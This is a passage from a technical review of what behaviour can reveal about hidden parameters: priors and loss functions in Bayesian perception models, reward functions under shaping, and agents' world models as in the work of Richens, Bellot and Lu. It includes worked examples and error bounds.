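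Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, found the same confusion in a more realistic model. They simulated a person who reproduces time intervals, then sampled the parameter settings that would produce similar responses. With 500 trials on short intervals and 500 on long ones, the inferred priors were considerably too narrow, and the estimates of sensory and motor noise traded off against each other. Running all 1,000 trials on one range of intervals helped only slightly. Fixing the motor noise at a separately measured value removed most of the problem.

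They recovered the prior more reliably in a simulated speed-judgement task. That task used two levels of visual contrast, and the lower one doubled the sensory noise. This fits the calculation for Anna and Ben, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

### When the cost of errors is also unknown

A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible error, and a Bayesian observer chooses the estimate with the lowest expected loss. Acerbi and colleagues explain that the expected loss is an integral of the prior, the likelihood and the loss multiplied together. If the loss can depend on the stimulus as well as the error, choices cannot separate it from the prior, just as data that depend only on the product ab cannot separate a from b. Someone who thinks distant flashes are twice as likely behaves exactly like someone who minds errors on distant flashes twice as much.

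Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, rule out that trade-off by assuming that the cost is the size of the error raised to a power p. They prove that another one remains when the sensory noise is small and the same on every trial. Let J be the Fisher information that the sensory signal carries about the stimulus, which is higher where people can distinguish finer differences. An observer with power p₁ and one prior then gives the same responses as an observer with power p₂ and the prior

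prior₂ ∝ prior₁ · J^((p₂ − p₁)/4).

An observer who simply reports the most probable stimulus counts as p = −1 in this formula.

Suppose someone judging the tilt of a bar has a uniform prior and minimises squared error (p = 2). If they discriminate tilts near the vertical twice as finely as diagonal ones, J is four times as high there. An analyst who assumes the person reports the most probable tilt will infer that the person considers vertical bars about 0.35 times as likely as diagonal ones, while an analyst who assumes p = 8 will infer that the person considers vertical bars 8 times as likely. Both analysts' models fit the judgements as well as the true model does.

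Data from two different small noise levels resolve this for almost all smooth priors and sensory codes, because each power predicts a different change in bias as the noise grows. Hahn and colleagues checked this on published data in which people judged the tilt of patterns shown for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst powers usually differed by less than 5, but splitting the same number of trials between two very different exposure times could raise the difference above 20. The full data set favoured a high power, such as 8, over the squared error that many earlier studies assumed.

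The exceptions have zero volume in the space of models, but one of them is a standard model of how people judge time intervals. It combines a lognormal prior with sensory noise that grows in proportion to the interval. In simulations, data from even four noise levels were not enough to identify the power, but training the observer to expect a different distribution of intervals made it identifiable. Anna and Ben are also exceptions because their posteriors are symmetric, with the mean, median and peak at the same point, so every power gives the same estimate at every noise level.

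All these results assume that the person is a Bayesian observer. If the best-fitting model fails to reproduce the observed biases and variability, that counts against the assumption.

### Different rewards, same choices

The same kind of ambiguity affects goals. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step from a state s to the next state s′. The agent maximises the total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. Now choose any bounded function Φ of the state and add

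γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every later Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the total for every plan shifts by the same amount and the best plan stays the best.

For example, take γ = 0.9 and a robot at an entrance. It can go to a café for a reward of 4, or through a hall to an office for a reward of 10 on arrival, and either visit ends its trip. The office route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes it. Now let Φ be 20 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. Entering the hall earns 18 and continuing to the office earns −10, so the route is still worth 18 − 9 = 9. Waiting in the hall earns −2 per step, so the robot still moves on to the office. Someone who read the new rewards literally might wrongly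 conclude that the robot prefers the hall to the office.

Optimal choices determine the rewards even less precisely than this, since any café reward below 9 would produce the same route. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite a result by Amin and Singh that only optimal behaviour in several environments can fully determine a reward function. Whether a new environment helps with Φ depends on what the reward can be a function of.

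Suppose a builder reroutes the hall door to an empty storeroom, and the robot knows this. If the rewards are attached to the action of going through the door, the robot with the altered rewards still earns 18 and goes through, while the original robot chooses the café. If the rewards are attached to the step from one state to another, reaching the storeroom earns nothing under either version and both robots choose the café. In that case no change to the building's layout can reveal Φ, because the additions cancel along every path.

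Ending the trial after one move would reveal the alteration, provided that stopping itself brings no reward or penalty. The altered robot would enter the hall for 18, while the original would take the café's 4. An analyst could also assume that the reward depends only on the robot's state after each step. This rules out the altered version, which gives 18 for arriving in the hall and −2 for staying there. All these remedies require the robot's goals to stay the same when its environment changes.

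### Extracting a world model from a policy

To infer the robot's rewards, the investigator had to know the building and assume that the robot knew it too. Richens and colleagues instead start with an agent whose goals are known and ask what they can infer about its environment from its choices. Their world model is a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

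The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Its states must all be visible to the agent and reachable from one another. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state eventually or on the next step, or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving any goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

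To estimate one transition probability P, the investigator does the following:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Both require it to try action a in state s a total of N times, returning to s after each attempt.
2. Require one first action if the agent intends to reach s′ at most k times, and a different first action if it intends to reach s′ more than k times.
3. Record the agent's first action.
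4. Raise k from 0 until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k", and divide that k by N.

Both ways achieve the same goal, so the agent's choice depends only on which is more probable. The method therefore avoids the lottery-ticket problem.

Suppose that P = 0.3 and N = 10. The number of successes then has a binomial distribution:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
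| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

In general, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

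The N attempts correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1, so in the example the bound is about 0.20 for the agent with δ = 0.5. At depth 2,001 it falls to 0.02. A mediocre agent's choices can therefore determine an accurate model if the agent remains as competent on long enough goals. Rare transitions are harder to estimate. If P = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 even for a perfect agent at depth 21, which is ten times the probability.

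Inferring transition probabilities from an agent's policy requires an agent that pursues long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent chooses the action most likely to succeed, so it would make the same choice between two actions whether their chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

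One experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also applies to the real environment, not to any model the agent has of it. If the investigator assumes instead that the agent performs well according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is inaccurate.

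### Choices after an intervention

An agent can have accurate beliefs about the effects of all its actions and still be unpredictable when something else changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. They assume the AI maximises expected benefit according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts what each treatment does in the training environment. They call such an agent "grounded".

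There are five equally common types of patient. Z records whether blood pressure is at a certain level, and a 1 under a treatment means the treatment works.

| Patient type | Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that sets Z to 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that both reproduce the table exactly. Under one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while under the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI's past behaviour is consistent with either model, so an observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

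The past behaviour does limit what the AI may believe. For types 1 and 4 the new drug changes nothing, because Z is already 1. These patients contribute 0.4 to the success rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0, a lead of 0.2 for treatment 1. The training data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond with Z set to 1, so these patients could shift the difference by up to 0.6 either way. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0.

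If most patients had already had Z = 1, the uncertain part would have been smaller and the observer might have been able to rule out one of the treatments. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition for ruling out a decision is exact, meaning that whenever it fails, there are two models that fit the behaviour but imply different best decisions. Observing the agent in further environments can narrow the range.

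Weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance), the limits of 0.4 and 0.8 rise to about 0.55 and 0.88. If the observer knows only that some mechanism has changed, they cannot rule out any decision.

Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible with an agent believing that its decisions are fair in this sense. Behaviour does partly constrain beliefs about harm. The medical AI could believe that treatment 1 harms nobody who would have done well on treatment 0, or that it harms up to 40% of all patients in this way.

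### One transition at a time

Real agents are rarely competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an imperfect agent bases each action only on its goal and the current state, then for any δ below 1 it will fail at some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition's probability.

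Their goals offer a choice between reaching s′ exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in n attempts. A perfect agent prefers the higher count as long as P exceeds (r + 1)/(n + 1). With P = 0.3 and n = 10, it first prefers the lower count at r = 3. The estimate is (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), or about 0.318. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

Lu and colleagues describe this as a tighter guarantee than the earlier one at limited depth, but it has a drawback at greater depth. The table compares the two bounds for P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1:

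| Attempts | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

The second term in the newer bound does not shrink with more attempts, because two neighbouring counts, such as 300 and 301 successes in 1,000 attempts, are almost equally likely and a slightly careless agent can choose either. By contrast, the choice between "at most k" and "more than k" becomes clearer as the number of attempts grows.

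The certification algorithm also requires the true value of P as an input. It computes which probabilities are consistent with the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true value is among them. It is therefore more useful for auditing an agent in a known environment than for discovering unknown dynamics. For example, it could check whether an agent has learned how the login step works in a long web task that depends on it. For transitions outside the certified set, Lu and colleagues prove that any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ appreciably from the true dynamics.

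### Do the three results conflict?

The titles suggest a disagreement, since one paper extracts a world model from behaviour, another describes the limits of behaviour, and the newest finds only pieces. But their assumptions differ:

| | Goals | Competence assumed | Environments observed | What behaviour determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | many, set by the investigator | near the best on all goals up to a given depth | one | all transition probabilities, within a bound |
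| Bellot and colleagues | one known measure of benefit | best choice by a model that is correct in training | one or more | a range for preferences after a change |
| Lu and colleagues | many, built around one transition | near the best on those goals | one | the probability of that transition, within a bound |

Suppose that, in the medical example, each time step brings a new patient and the state is the previous patient's blood pressure and outcome. This environment meets all of Richens and colleagues' conditions. If the AI could also pursue long sequences of goals, their procedure would recover how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. Under treatment 1, for example, 40% of patients have Z = 1 and a good outcome. But both of Bellot and colleagues' causal models give exactly these frequencies, so the extracted world model would not show which treatment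 the AI would choose once every patient took the new drug.

The results are therefore compatible. The extraction procedure determines the effects of actions that the agent can already take, and setting Z directly was not one of them. If the AI could prescribe the second drug and were competent at goals that involved doing so, the procedure would distinguish the two models. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that transition probabilities generally do not reveal which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

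The impossibility result of Lu and colleagues does not refute the extraction theorem either, because it allows goal depth to grow without limit, whereas the theorem fixes a depth in advance. The theorem's proof also uses only a small set of goals, so an agent could fail at many others without affecting the estimate.

Both methods of extraction are hard to interpret without knowing the agent's competence δ, which compares its success with the best possible success. Calculating the best possible success normally requires the transition probabilities that the investigator wants to find. An investigator who does not know the environment can still use either method to estimate every transition probability, but without independent evidence of the agent's competence, they cannot tell which estimates describe the environment and which reflect the agent's mistakes.
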